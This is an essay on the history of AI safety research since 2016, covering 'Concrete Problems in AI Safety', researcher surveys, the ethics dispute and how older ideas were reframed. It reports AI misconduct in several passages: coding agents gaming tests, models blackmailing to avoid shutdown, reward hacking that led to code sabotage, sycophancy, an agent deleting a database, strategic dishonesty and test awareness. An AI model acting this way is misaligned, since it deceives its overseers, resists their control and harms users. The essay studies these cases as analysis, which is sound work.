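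Another of the five shows how the older worries could lead to an ordinary experiment. David Krueger and colleagues considered a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot can predict better by waking the owner early, when the answer is nearly always yes. Distributional shift usually comes from outside a learning system, but here the system causes it because that makes its task easier. The researchers demonstrated this kind of behaviour in experiments and found a way to prevent it.

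The panel was cautious about combining the two kinds of research. Its members agreed that being able to interpret a system would help with every safety problem. They also saw reward hacking as a system finding adversarial examples for its own reward function. But there was a warning that near-term and long-term problems can look alike and still need different solutions. If so, the council was too optimistic in 2016 when it expected work on current risks to be the best preparation for later ones.

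By December 2025, the largest of these events was no longer part of a machine learning conference. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, held an alignment workshop in San Diego just before NeurIPS, and more than 300 people attended. In *AI in 2025*, a post based on the workshop's opening remarks, Gleave (2025) calls it FAR.AI's largest so far. FAR.AI had held its first workshop a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

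Adam Gleave's examples were quite different from those Mallah could offer in Pittsburgh. During a company's real training runs, coding agents had altered programs to make them appear to pass their tests. In simulated offices, many different models had resorted to blackmail after reading emails suggesting that someone was going to shut them down. Anthropic researchers had found that a model that learned to hack its rewards went on to sabotage code in a way that would make further reward hacking easier. Researchers had designed some of these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so they do not show how often models would behave this way in normal use. But other laboratories could repeat the tests, which nobody could have done with an imagined superintelligence in 2016.

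Attendance had roughly tripled since the ICLR workshop, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. In New York and Barcelona, the organisers had put their workshop inside a conference so that machine learning researchers who were there for something else would come across it. People who want to attend FAR.AI's workshops have to contact the organisation first, which is closer to the arrangement for MIRI's colloquium, which ended the day before ICML began.

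## What mainstream researchers said and what surveys found

The people at these workshops had chosen to attend, and most machine learning researchers went to none of them, so the attendees' interest is weak evidence about the rest of the field. People often confuse three separate questions about how researchers responded to the work of 2016: whether they accepted the research problems, whether they accepted the long-term argument, and whether they were willing to work on either. A researcher might agree that reward hacking is a real fault and still think Bostrom was wrong about superintelligence, or accept Bostrom's argument and still spend a whole career on speech recognition.

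### Prominent sceptics

Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, made the best-known dismissal when he compared worrying about the long-term dangers of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn recalled the remark when she introduced her podcast with Amodei. The comparison implies that the problem might be real one day but that it is too early to worry about it. Conn answered that overpopulation is already a problem, and that people who solved it now would not have to face it again later. Her answer works only if the present and future problems have the same solution. Amodei hoped this was true of AI safety, but nobody had shown it.

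Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, the leading figures in deep learning, all signed the Future of Life Institute's mild letter in 2015. But a researcher who was starting a doctorate on AI safety around that time remembers all three playing down the danger of machines escaping human control. By this account, Bengio soon went from treating the concern as nonsense to thinking it valid and worth a few people's time, although he thought the field had more pressing problems.

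Hinton and Bengio later changed their minds, and in 2023 both signed a short public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign and remains sceptical. By then language models could do far more than any system of 2016, and that is a more likely reason for Hinton and Bengio's change of mind than any paper from that year.

A person's standing in the field also affected whether researchers listened to them. Russell had co-written the main AI textbook, so nobody could call him an outsider, as they did Bostrom. But the same researcher recalls that people in deep learning dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the approaches that came before machine learning. Amodei, Olah and Schulman were harder to dismiss on those grounds because they worked on deep learning themselves.

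### Praise and polite indifference

Amodei told Conn's podcast that AI researchers had been "extremely positive" about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", more than he had expected. His main example was Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had argued publicly against worrying about long-term risk. According to Amodei, a news article quoted Etzioni as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought people like Etzioni had objected mostly to how vague earlier warnings were, because nobody had explained how to work on the problem. The new paper described problems that a researcher could write a paper about.

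In the remark, as Amodei reported it, Etzioni approved of the questions and the people asking them but did not mention superintelligence. Amodei did not claim that Etzioni had changed his mind about it.

Amodei also said he had never met anyone who thought that no one should work on unintended behaviour in AI systems. But he added that people agreed just as readily that someone should prevent unfair treatment, economic harm and security failures. A researcher can agree that someone else should prevent a bad thing without doing anything about it. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and interviewed Amodei for the podcast, remembered raising social questions with fellow engineers, who would tell him that was nice and that he should get back to work.

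Amodei had also heard AI researchers leave the subject to others, and he didn't much mind. He said research depends on specialisation, so even a large part of the field could reasonably leave safety to others if enough people worked on it. He thought too few people had been working on it a year earlier, but that the number was now rising. Since he joined OpenAI, several people had told him they wanted to work on these topics. This suggests some willingness, but people who want to do safety research are more likely than others to approach someone who has written a paper on it. The paper was also only about two months old when the podcast came out, so few of them could have done any of the work yet.

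The doctoral student remembers a less enthusiastic reception from the same period. When strangers at conferences asked about the student's work, the student said it aimed to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. The strangers said that was cool and described their own work, on computer vision, for example. When the student asked whether they worried that AI might kill everyone, they said they didn't really think about it. The student felt like a member of a cult whom people were humouring until they could change the subject.

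These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe reactions to different topics. Amodei reported that researchers were enthusiastic about the problem of a cleaning robot that breaks vases, while the student reported that they were merely polite about human extinction. Conn noticed the same division at the White House symposia that summer. Speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described research on control, transparency and bias, which also matters for more advanced systems. Amodei and the student were both committed to safety research, though, and each described only the people they happened to meet.

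### Four surveys

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first large survey of the period. They wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, they kept the survey to 12 minutes and did not mention its subject in the invitation.

Three years later, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues extended the survey to six leading conferences and journals. All three surveys included a question on whether safety research should be prioritized more than it was at the time.

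| Year | Replies | What counted as AI safety research | Wanted it to have more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Research mainly aimed at reducing the potential risks of AI, and not at making it more capable | 48% |
| 2019 | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | Making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at following its operator's intentions | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | The 2016 definition | 70% |

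A 2022 survey had 738 respondents from the original two conferences, and its result on this question was only slightly below the 2023 result.

The definition matters because people may support one kind of safety research and not another. In 2016 the examples of safety research were making algorithms easier to interpret, long-term existential risk, formal verification and policy research. In 2019 they were interpretability, robustness to distributional shift or hostile inputs, and alignment with the operator's true intentions. The 2019 list omitted existential risk, and Zhang and colleagues warned that the new definition might explain the apparent growth in support.

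The 2023 survey makes it less likely that the change of wording in 2019 explains the rise in support from 48% to 70%. Grace and colleagues went back to the 2016 definition, which included existential risk among its examples, and support was still about 70%. They gave some respondents a version that added research on bias and fairness as an example, and found no significant difference in the answers.

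Respondents judged what priority safety research should have "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and the amount of that research grew between the surveys. A researcher who wanted twice as much in 2016 and saw the amount double by 2023 would move from "more" to "about the same" without changing their view. This makes the rise in the percentages more striking. But respondents weren't asked who should do the extra work, and they could answer "much more" without intending to do any of it.

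Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring involvement by asking people to rate their familiarity with safety research from 0, for someone hearing of it for the first time, to 4, for someone who had, for example, worked on it. Only 3% said they were not familiar at all, and 15% said they were very familiar. Under the 2019 definition, anyone who had published on adversarial examples could honestly give the top answer, which may explain why 15% seems high for a subject that had barely existed at these conferences in 2015.

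### What respondents thought of the long-term argument

In 2016 and 2023, some respondents read a version of Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then said whether the argument pointed at an important problem, how hard the problem was and how valuable it would be to work on it now.

In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents called the problem Russell described important or among the most important in the field, and another 31% called it moderately important. Only 11% said it was not a real problem. Yet 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and 8% thought it more valuable. This is the clearest evidence that researchers could accept the argument without wanting to act on it. Many respondents evidently agreed with Russell that the problem was real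 and with Ng that it could wait.

By 2023 the share who called it very important or among the most important problems had reached 54%. The share who thought it harder than other problems rose from 33% to 57%. Respondents still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

Even these answers are hard to interpret. A person could endorse Russell's argument because of superintelligence, or because of a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to collect it again. Other questions tested the older framing more directly. One concerned the argument for an intelligence explosion, which the surveys described as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, once AI systems do nearly all research. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct in the 41–60% band.

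The 2023 survey also asked how likely it was that some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have each of 11 traits. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues meant by reward hacking. Respondents considered taking actions to gain power the least likely trait, and it was the only one that the median respondent put below an even chance. Omohundro and Bostrom had expected almost any capable agent with a goal to try to gain power. Researchers were therefore much more willing to accept the kind of fault described in 2016 than this older prediction.

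In 2016 the median respondent nevertheless gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median in 2023 was also 5%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. The result comes from more than one wording of the question. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research project that runs these surveys, each respondent answered two questions drawn from four versions. Three versions had a median of 5%, and the fourth, which asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10%.

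A number like 5% is still a poor measure of belief. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People who saw examples of other rare events gave far lower figures. Wording also affected forecasts of progress. In 2023, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks.

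Respondents could also consider the danger real and think poorly of the public debate about it. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 2012–2013 poll of four groups of experts, who expected machines to reach superintelligence less than 30 years after reaching a high general level of ability. The 2016 survey's authors acknowledged that Bostrom had inspired it too, and that Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute had supported it. People in the older safety community thus influenced which questions researchers answered. A survey designed by sceptics might have asked about other dangers first, though this influence doesn't make the answers wrong.

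### Who replied

Most researchers who received these surveys did not reply. In 2023, 15 of every 100 people contacted replied, so if 70% of respondents wanted more safety research, that is about 10 of the 100. The views of the 85 who didn't reply are unknown. A larger sample would reduce random error but not the bias that comes from who chooses to reply.

The researchers checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents. In 2016, respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents, and had fewer citations, about 2,700 compared with 4,500. Grace and colleagues called these differences small, but they are too large to be due to chance. The 2019 respondents also had fewer citations than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found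 that most groups had replied at similar rates.

These checks can rule out some large distortions, but they can't show whether people who worry about AI were more likely to finish the survey than others of the same age and country. So the surveys are good evidence that concern about AI was common among researchers, but weaker evidence of how common it was.

### Did the work of 2016 change minds?

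The timing is consistent with crediting "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the other work of 2016 with the rise in support for safety research. The first survey closed on 28 June 2016, the month the paper appeared, so most respondents probably answered before they could have read it. Their answers fairly reflect opinion before the paper, though not before the Future of Life Institute's letter and grants of 2015.

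The surveys also help rule out some other explanations for the rise in support. ChatGPT can't have caused most of it, because support was already nearly as high in the 2022 survey, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers also hadn't come to expect powerful AI much sooner by then. In the 2016 survey, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and moved to 2047 only in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a date of 2060 for a similar milestone, from the 2019 survey. Opinion about an intelligence explosion hardly changed either. More researchers had come to see safety research as worthwhile without changing their forecasts, as one would expect if a paper had made the work look practical.

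But several other causes would probably have had the same effect. AI systems entered many more products between 2016 and 2022, and researchers saw them fail. In the 2019 survey, the problems that respondents most wanted companies and governments to manage carefully included bias in criminal justice, unsafe self-driving cars and mass surveillance. The 2016 and 2023 surveys defined safety research broadly enough to include work on any of these. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information, such as through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone with that worry might well want more safety research without having heard of reward hacking.

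Many of the people who published in 2022 had not yet begun research in 2015, so the average opinion in the field could shift even if no individual changed their mind. The 2019 survey returned to some people who had answered in 2016, allowing their forecasts to be compared over time. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues recommended tracking the same people's attitudes in future. None of the published results show whether respondents had read the work of 2016 or whether it influenced them, so the surveys can't separate its effect from other influences.

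AI Impacts has continued the series with *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents a survey from 2024 and sums up respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Further surveys can track opinion after 2023, but they can't show why it changed after 2016.

### What safety researchers publish

Published papers are better evidence of willingness than survey answers, because somebody had to do the work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics, which here mostly means the study of how AI systems affect people now, for example through discrimination or the collection of data without consent.

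The two collections are almost equal in size, but the fields may not be. For ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took everything published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with 383 papers from their own earlier review and added others from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including MIRI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind. A different list of researchers and organisations would have produced a different number of safety papers, and neither collection's size shows what share of all AI research concerns safety.

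One of the two authors then read each paper's title and abstract and assigned the paper up to three kinds of risk. The most common group of risks in safety papers was "system misspecification and misidentification". It includes technical faults that any machine learning researcher would recognise as ordinary, such as poor choices of model, programs that fit their training data too closely, and unreliable benchmarks.

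Several of the problems from 2016 were easy to find in the safety papers. Unsafe exploration was one of the eight main groups, and another covered changing data, including distributional shift. A third, for systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, included reward hacking, wireheading and recursive self-improvement, a central worry of the older programme. "Side effects of greedy agent behavior", however, was listed among the risks for the ethics papers. The match with the 2016 list partly reflects how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose to sort the papers, since they drew up the detailed categories themselves and took the main ones from earlier studies. Even so, a large body of research fits under the headings that Amodei and colleagues proposed.

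The papers are less informative about what their authors believe. Someone who publishes on distributional shift may be preparing for superintelligence or trying to improve a medical scanner, and the abstract may be the same either way.

### The dispute with AI ethics

As safety research became more respectable, critics raised a different objection from Ng's. They argued that it draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm, such as job applicants rejected because of a biased program or people arrested because of a mistaken face match. In their view, officials, journalists and funders have limited time and money, and whatever they spend on hypothetical machines can't go to helping these people. Some critics go further and describe talk of human extinction as a kind of advertising by companies that want their products to seem powerful.

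Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat the dispute as partly a struggle over scarce resources, including money and public attention. They describe four ways the two sides deal with each other. The first is open confrontation, which can reveal hidden assumptions but often turns into personal attacks. The second is refusing to discuss the disagreement. In the third, the two sides share conferences and committees but keep to their own subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the fourth, critical bridging, in which researchers state their disagreements openly and look for problems they can work on together.

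"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left fairness and privacy to others, largely following the arrangement in which each side keeps to its own subject. That avoided a quarrel, but the boundary was awkward from the beginning. Amodei blamed the photo software's labelling of Black people partly on distributional shift, while a researcher in AI ethics would call it racial discrimination. Raji and Dobbe later criticised the paper from the ethics side.

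One reply to the critics is that the idea of dangerous AI can't have started as marketing for DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, because Yudkowsky was writing about it in 2001, years before any of them existed. This is true, but the companies could still use the idea in their marketing.

A second reply is that concern about one kind of harm need not reduce concern about the other. The surveys give this some support. In 2019 researchers rated preventing bias in criminal justice among the most important tasks for companies and governments, and 68% also wanted more safety research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar breadth among 272 experts who rated 24 risks in late 2025. The five harms they expected to be most severe over the next five years included dangerous capabilities and weapons, but also false information and the concentration of power. They thought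 that if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than extinction.

However, none of these studies measured whether money or attention for long-term safety had reduced the amount given to present harms. Survey respondents can worry about both, but a funder with a fixed budget who spends more on one has less for the other. That part of the objection remains open, and testing it would require records of grants, news coverage and legislation.

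A third reply is that the two fields increasingly study the same things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven concerns that appear often in both, including interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, distributional shift and malicious use, though the emphasis differs. Suppose a hospital program that is right about 95% of patients is put to use in a new city. There it is still right about 95% of the majority, but only 70% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, so its overall accuracy falls only to 92.5%. A safety researcher might study why performance dropped and whether the program could have detected the change. An ethics researcher would want to know why accuracy fell only for the minority. A method for detecting the shift would help both.

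Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the two sets of abstracts were. A language program turned each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and lists that pointed in similar directions scored higher. The scores rose over the years, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. The researchers caution that AI writing tools, which many researchers now use, may explain some of the rise by making all abstracts sound more alike.

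Their proposal is most convincing for problems such as the hospital program, where the same research serves both purposes. It helps less with the original disagreement, because they deliberately did not try to reconcile the two communities and their values. Two researchers could build the detector together and still disagree about whether the next grant should go to helping patients the program has already failed or to studying machines that nobody has built.

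## Whether the older framing was left behind or translated

Critics from AI ethics object to research on hypothetical machines, so their objection applies to the work of 2016 only if that work continued the older programme. To break with that programme, the work had to give up at least some of its assumptions rather than just rename them. The comparison can start with vocabulary, because several terms that researchers used around 2016 had older equivalents.

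### The older terms and their successors

| Older term | Counterpart around 2016 | What researchers kept | What they dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Reward hacking | An agent that raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose | The need for an agent that tampers with the source of its own reward |
| Reduced impact | Negative side effects | The hope of a general penalty on change, without a list of everything worth protecting | A machine powerful enough to transform the world |
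| Value loading | Preference learning | The belief that people can't fully write down what they want | The need to get all human values right before a superintelligence starts work |
| Corrigibility | Interruptibility | A machine that does not learn to avoid interruption | Honesty towards its programmers, repair of broken safety measures, and successors that also obey |

Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking "a generalization of the wireheading problem". They listed six ways it can happen, only one of which is the tampering that Omohundro and Bostrom described. The others include ordinary faults, such as an advertising algorithm continuing to promote whatever was briefly popular.

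For side effects, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" credited an informal discussion by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford who had asked in 2012 for help with the mathematics of reduced impact. It also noted a similarity to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in mainstream AI research in 1969. The frame problem is the difficulty of describing an action in logic without also listing everything it leaves unchanged.

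Value loading is Bostrom's name for the task of getting human values into a machine's goals. Preference learning is a much smaller task, at least as Christiano and his colleagues practised it in 2017, when they used comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Corrigibility probably lost the most in translation, since Orseau and Armstrong took up only one part of it.

None of the five "concrete problems" corresponded to rapid self-improvement or deliberate deception. Amodei and colleagues came close to describing deception when they imagined a cleaning robot that hides from people so they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. But that robot is exploiting a badly chosen reward, not pretending to be harmless until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Other groups kept these worries. The 2015 priorities document covered systems that rewrite themselves, and MIRI's machine learning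 agenda covered systems that deceive their operators.

Safe exploration and distributional shift came from machine learning and neighboring fields, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could review a large body of research on them, some of it from control engineering and econometrics. The paper found less research on badly chosen objectives and called its aim there "more exploratory". Much of the earlier work it cited on wireheading came from a conference and a journal devoted to artificial general intelligence, which few machine learning researchers read.

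The list of five therefore had mixed origins, and worry about harmful machines predated Yudkowsky's work. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked AI researchers to find a formal version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot must not harm people. Etzioni later argued against worrying about long-term risk.

### The case for translation

The cleaning robot and Bostrom's paperclip maker are each a single agent with an explicit objective that a single designer chose badly. Each searches for whatever scores best, whether or not the designer would approve. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a learning system has an "adversarial relationship" with its reward function, which is also a fair description of Bostrom's AI that paralyses people's faces into smiles.

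This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who had never heard of superintelligence could have invented the same robot. Reinforcement learning researchers had worked with one agent and one reward long before Bostrom's book, and both they and Bostrom drew on the mathematics of expected utility.

The acknowledgements are stronger evidence of a link to the older safety community. Amodei and colleagues thanked 29 people for comments or discussions. Most worked at Google, OpenAI or universities, but at least seven had ties to that community or its funders. Daniel Dewey and the philosopher Toby Ord had worked at Bostrom's institute. Jessica Taylor was at MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff had written a paper with Yudkowsky. Viktoriya Krakovna had helped to found the Future of Life Institute. Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead worked for Open Philanthropy, which was also funding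 Russell's centre at Berkeley. They also acknowledged Christiano's grant from the Future of Life Institute, so money from the 2015 programme directly supported one of the paper's six authors.

Some people worked on both the older problems and the newer ones. Armstrong had written about reduced impact and utility indifference before he helped define safe interruptibility. Orseau, his co-author on that work, had helped invent the "delusion box" in 2011. Amodei and colleagues later proposed a more realistic version of it as an experiment. Orseau also gave them detailed comments.

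"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites roughly 170 works, most of them ordinary computer science or statistics. But its paragraph on the "Futurist Community" cites four works from Bostrom's institute and five from MIRI, and acknowledges that MIRI had already studied some of the paper's issues, including wireheading and the fact that something physical has to compute a reward.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests "variable indifference" as one defence against reward hacking. The agent would maximise its reward without trying to influence certain things, such as its reward function or how people behave. This is close to Armstrong's 2010 note, in which he wanted an AI that would not try to influence whether a set of explosives went off.

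Bostrom evidently recognised the problems as his own. In his submission to the White House, which MIRI reprinted, he recommended four of them and wrote that progress on interruptibility would help ensure people could halt "even high capability AI systems" in an emergency. But this is only Bostrom's reading of the work. X, the Google offshoot, recommended nearly the same topics as a way to make better products.

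The people, money and citations show that many of the ideas came from the older programme. But researchers could have adopted those ideas without its assumptions, just as chemists inherited much of their equipment from alchemists without sharing their aims.

### The case for a break

The clearest change was that others could now test researchers' ideas and find them wrong. Amodei and colleagues suggested training an agent to play Atari games while it asked to see only a few of its rewards. They also proposed harder versions, one in which the agent could alter the score on the screen but not the real score, and another in which it had to pause the game to see the score. A promising idea for supervising agents might fail such a test, but nobody could have run a similar test on the older thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips.

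Some ideas failed once researchers worked them out in detail. For example, one penalty on side effects gave a robot a reason to put a vase it had rescued back in danger.

The new problems were worth solving even if the long-term argument was wrong, so a researcher who thought superintelligence impossible could still accept the reasons for working on them. Amodei and colleagues thought small accidents mattered in themselves and because they could cause "a justified loss of trust" in automated systems. They found the risk of larger accidents harder to judge but thought it prudent to prepare for them.

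By this standard, the attempts of 2015 and 2016 differ a good deal. MIRI's machine learning agenda translated the older framing. MIRI still wanted solutions that would hold however capable the system became, and much of the agenda would be pointless if very capable systems were impossible.

Russell also kept the older diagnosis, that a highly capable machine with the wrong objective is dangerous, but he proposed a different remedy. Orseau and Armstrong combined the older and newer approaches in one paper, proving one theorem about an algorithm that is easy to run and another about an ideal agent that can't be built.

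"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" moved furthest from the older framing. It focused on accidents of any size instead of the destruction of humanity, and it opened the work to anyone who could train a neural network instead of a small circle of theorists. It kept the older framing's single agent with an explicit objective. The Future of Life Institute's open letter is the hardest to place because its wording suited people on both sides of the question.

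### Two opposite complaints

If the older problems mattered because of superintelligence, a version of them that applies without superintelligence may leave out the hard part. Andrew Critch gave a reason one might think so in his submission to the White House, which MIRI also reprinted, although he was not writing about "Concrete Problems". He wanted a theory that people could use to reason about a superintelligent machine before they ran it, "even in testing phases". Experiments with simulated vases can't supply this, because the agents in them are too simple to know that they are being tested, and a method that works on them might fail on an agent that does know.

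A method can be productive for years and still be no use for the problem that worried people in the first place. So the fact that Christiano and Amodei got further with easier problems doesn't answer the complaint that the reframing left the hard part behind. Nor does the fact that nobody could study the hard part by experiment in 2016, or that MIRI's attempt to study it by theory soon stalled.

Other critics think far too much of the older programme survived. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, treats the field as an "epistemic community", roughly a network of people who share values and a sense of what counts as knowledge. They trace how the ideas of existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) brought several groups together. They also describe how these ideas develop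 and spread through career advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

Princeton CITP, a university centre where Ahmed worked on this research, describes a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". It adds that members work in industry, universities and policy organisations, so they will keep influencing debates about AI.

"Concrete Problems" fits this account quite well, since it was meant partly to build agreement among credible researchers. The surveys of AI researchers also had links to Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute.

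An account of how the ideas spread and who funded them can't show that they are false. People can spread a true belief through forums and prizes as easily as a mistaken one, and researchers can test whether agents hack their rewards without knowing who funded the question.

The critics have commitments of their own. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast about the journal issue in which the study appeared, quotes the argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. The summary of Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, and claims that much of this is rooted in American hostility to China. That may be true of some later arguments for racing ahead, but it explains little about 2016, since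 neither the cleaning robot nor the off-switch game depends on who builds AI first.

A milder criticism, made in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, is that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its baggage. Much of the work of 2016 was meant to reduce this isolation. Orseau and Armstrong took their theorem to an established conference, and the organisers of "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" held their workshops at two of the largest conferences.

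Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at Bostrom's institute, objected more specifically that studies of AI safety have adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal. An animal has one viewpoint and carries out one sequence of actions, and its ancestors survived long enough to reproduce. AI systems have no such ancestry, so they won't necessarily turn out the same way.

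The cleaning robot is an animal in this sense, with one body and one job, but a company that runs thousands of copies of a language model, each answering a different question and then stopping, has built something else. Omohundro could answer that his argument never relied on evolution, because the chess robot resists shutdown only to win more games. That is a good answer for any system that plans towards a lasting goal, but it doesn't refute Drexler's point that capable systems need not be built that way. Amodei and colleagues were careful to say that the kinds of system they discussed were not the only possible ones.

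The two complaints are compatible because they concern different parts of the older framing. The theorists objected that Amodei and colleagues had dropped the assumption that the agent would be superintelligent. Drexler objects to an assumption that Amodei and colleagues kept, that there would be a single agent pursuing its objective.

### Harm without an accident

Keeping that assumption had a drawback. By 2019 analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system does something unintended, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out some risks. GovAI's summary of the article gives the example of AI's possible effects on nuclear deterrence.

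Suppose AI lets each of two nuclear powers track the other's submarines. Both systems work as their designers intended, and neither government is using them maliciously. But each government now fears it could lose its missiles in a surprise attack, so in a crisis each has a stronger reason to fire first. The danger comes from the situation the technology has created, and no improvement to either system's objective function would remove it.

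Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural perspective. It involves asking, for example, whether a technology sets private gain against public harm, or makes competitors believe that the winner will take everything. A company that believes this may skip safety tests that its engineers know how to run. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that draws on their work, likewise argues that sorting risks into accidents and misuse "misses a great deal".

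In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger, who had commented on "Concrete Problems", objected to using the word "accident" for catastrophes that nobody intends but that result from negligence. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" instead suggested that nobody in particular had done wrong.

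Shah is right about ordinary usage, and the 2016 definition allows for blame because it mentions poor design, but that blame falls on the designer. In the Uber crash in Arizona, investigators also blamed the company's safety culture, and a researcher looking only for faults in an objective function would have missed that.

How much this matters depends on what AI safety is supposed to cover. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this definition is appealing but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. Under it, the submarines, biased software and the cleaning robot would all belong to one subject. Amodei and colleagues supported work on fairness and privacy but defined their own subject more narrowly,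 as harm that a better-designed agent would not cause.

### The same list ten years later

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) allows a rough check on how well the categories lasted. It came out of a meeting in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including AI company staff, academics and government officials.

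| Topic in 2016 | Place in the Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A main topic under specification, and a leading concern for people who test models |
| Scalable oversight | A main topic under control, now mostly about weaker systems that oversee stronger ones |
| Distributional shift | Part of robustness, where most of the attention goes to deliberate attacks |
| Negative side effects | No heading of its own |
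| Safe exploration | No heading; the closest idea is to release systems gradually, as in drug trials |
| Learning preferences | Assistance games appear as one possible method |
| Interruptibility | One of ten principles for managing AI agents |

Reward hacking is now a more serious problem than a robot closing its eyes. The Singapore Consensus describes chatbots that learned to pander to users because training rewarded them for saying what people approved of, and it links such behaviour to psychosis and suicide. In another case, a system wrote "let's hack" before exploiting weaknesses in how its programming was scored.

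Side effects are still a concern. In July 2025, for example, an AI coding agent wiped a software company's database. But the preferred remedy has changed. In 2016, researchers hoped that penalizing side effects would train agents to avoid them. The Singapore Consensus instead recommends research on sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can access.

The two worries with no counterpart in 2016 have both returned. The Singapore Consensus discusses "strategic dishonesty" in recent models, and models that can tell when they are being tested. When Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of how it would otherwise behave. The Singapore Consensus also calls for research on how plausible, and how close, an unmanageable "intelligence explosion" might be. It cites Omohundro's paper on the basic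 AI drives as a source on sabotage by AI systems.

This supports the complaint that the hard part was missing. Danaher had foreseen the difficulty in 2014, but little of the work on the five problems prepared anyone for a model that can tell it is being tested. It also partly supports Amodei's side, because researchers made progress on the question only once they had models to examine. Much of it is still a forecast. The Singapore Consensus holds that current systems are not capable enough to escape human control, and calls assessing that risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

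The systems that worry people have also moved back towards the kind Bostrom described. The Singapore Consensus is mainly about general-purpose AI and leaves out self-driving cars. It argues that systems are hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy, so it is easy to control. The office-cleaning robot of 2016 is more like the lawn mower than like the systems the document covers.

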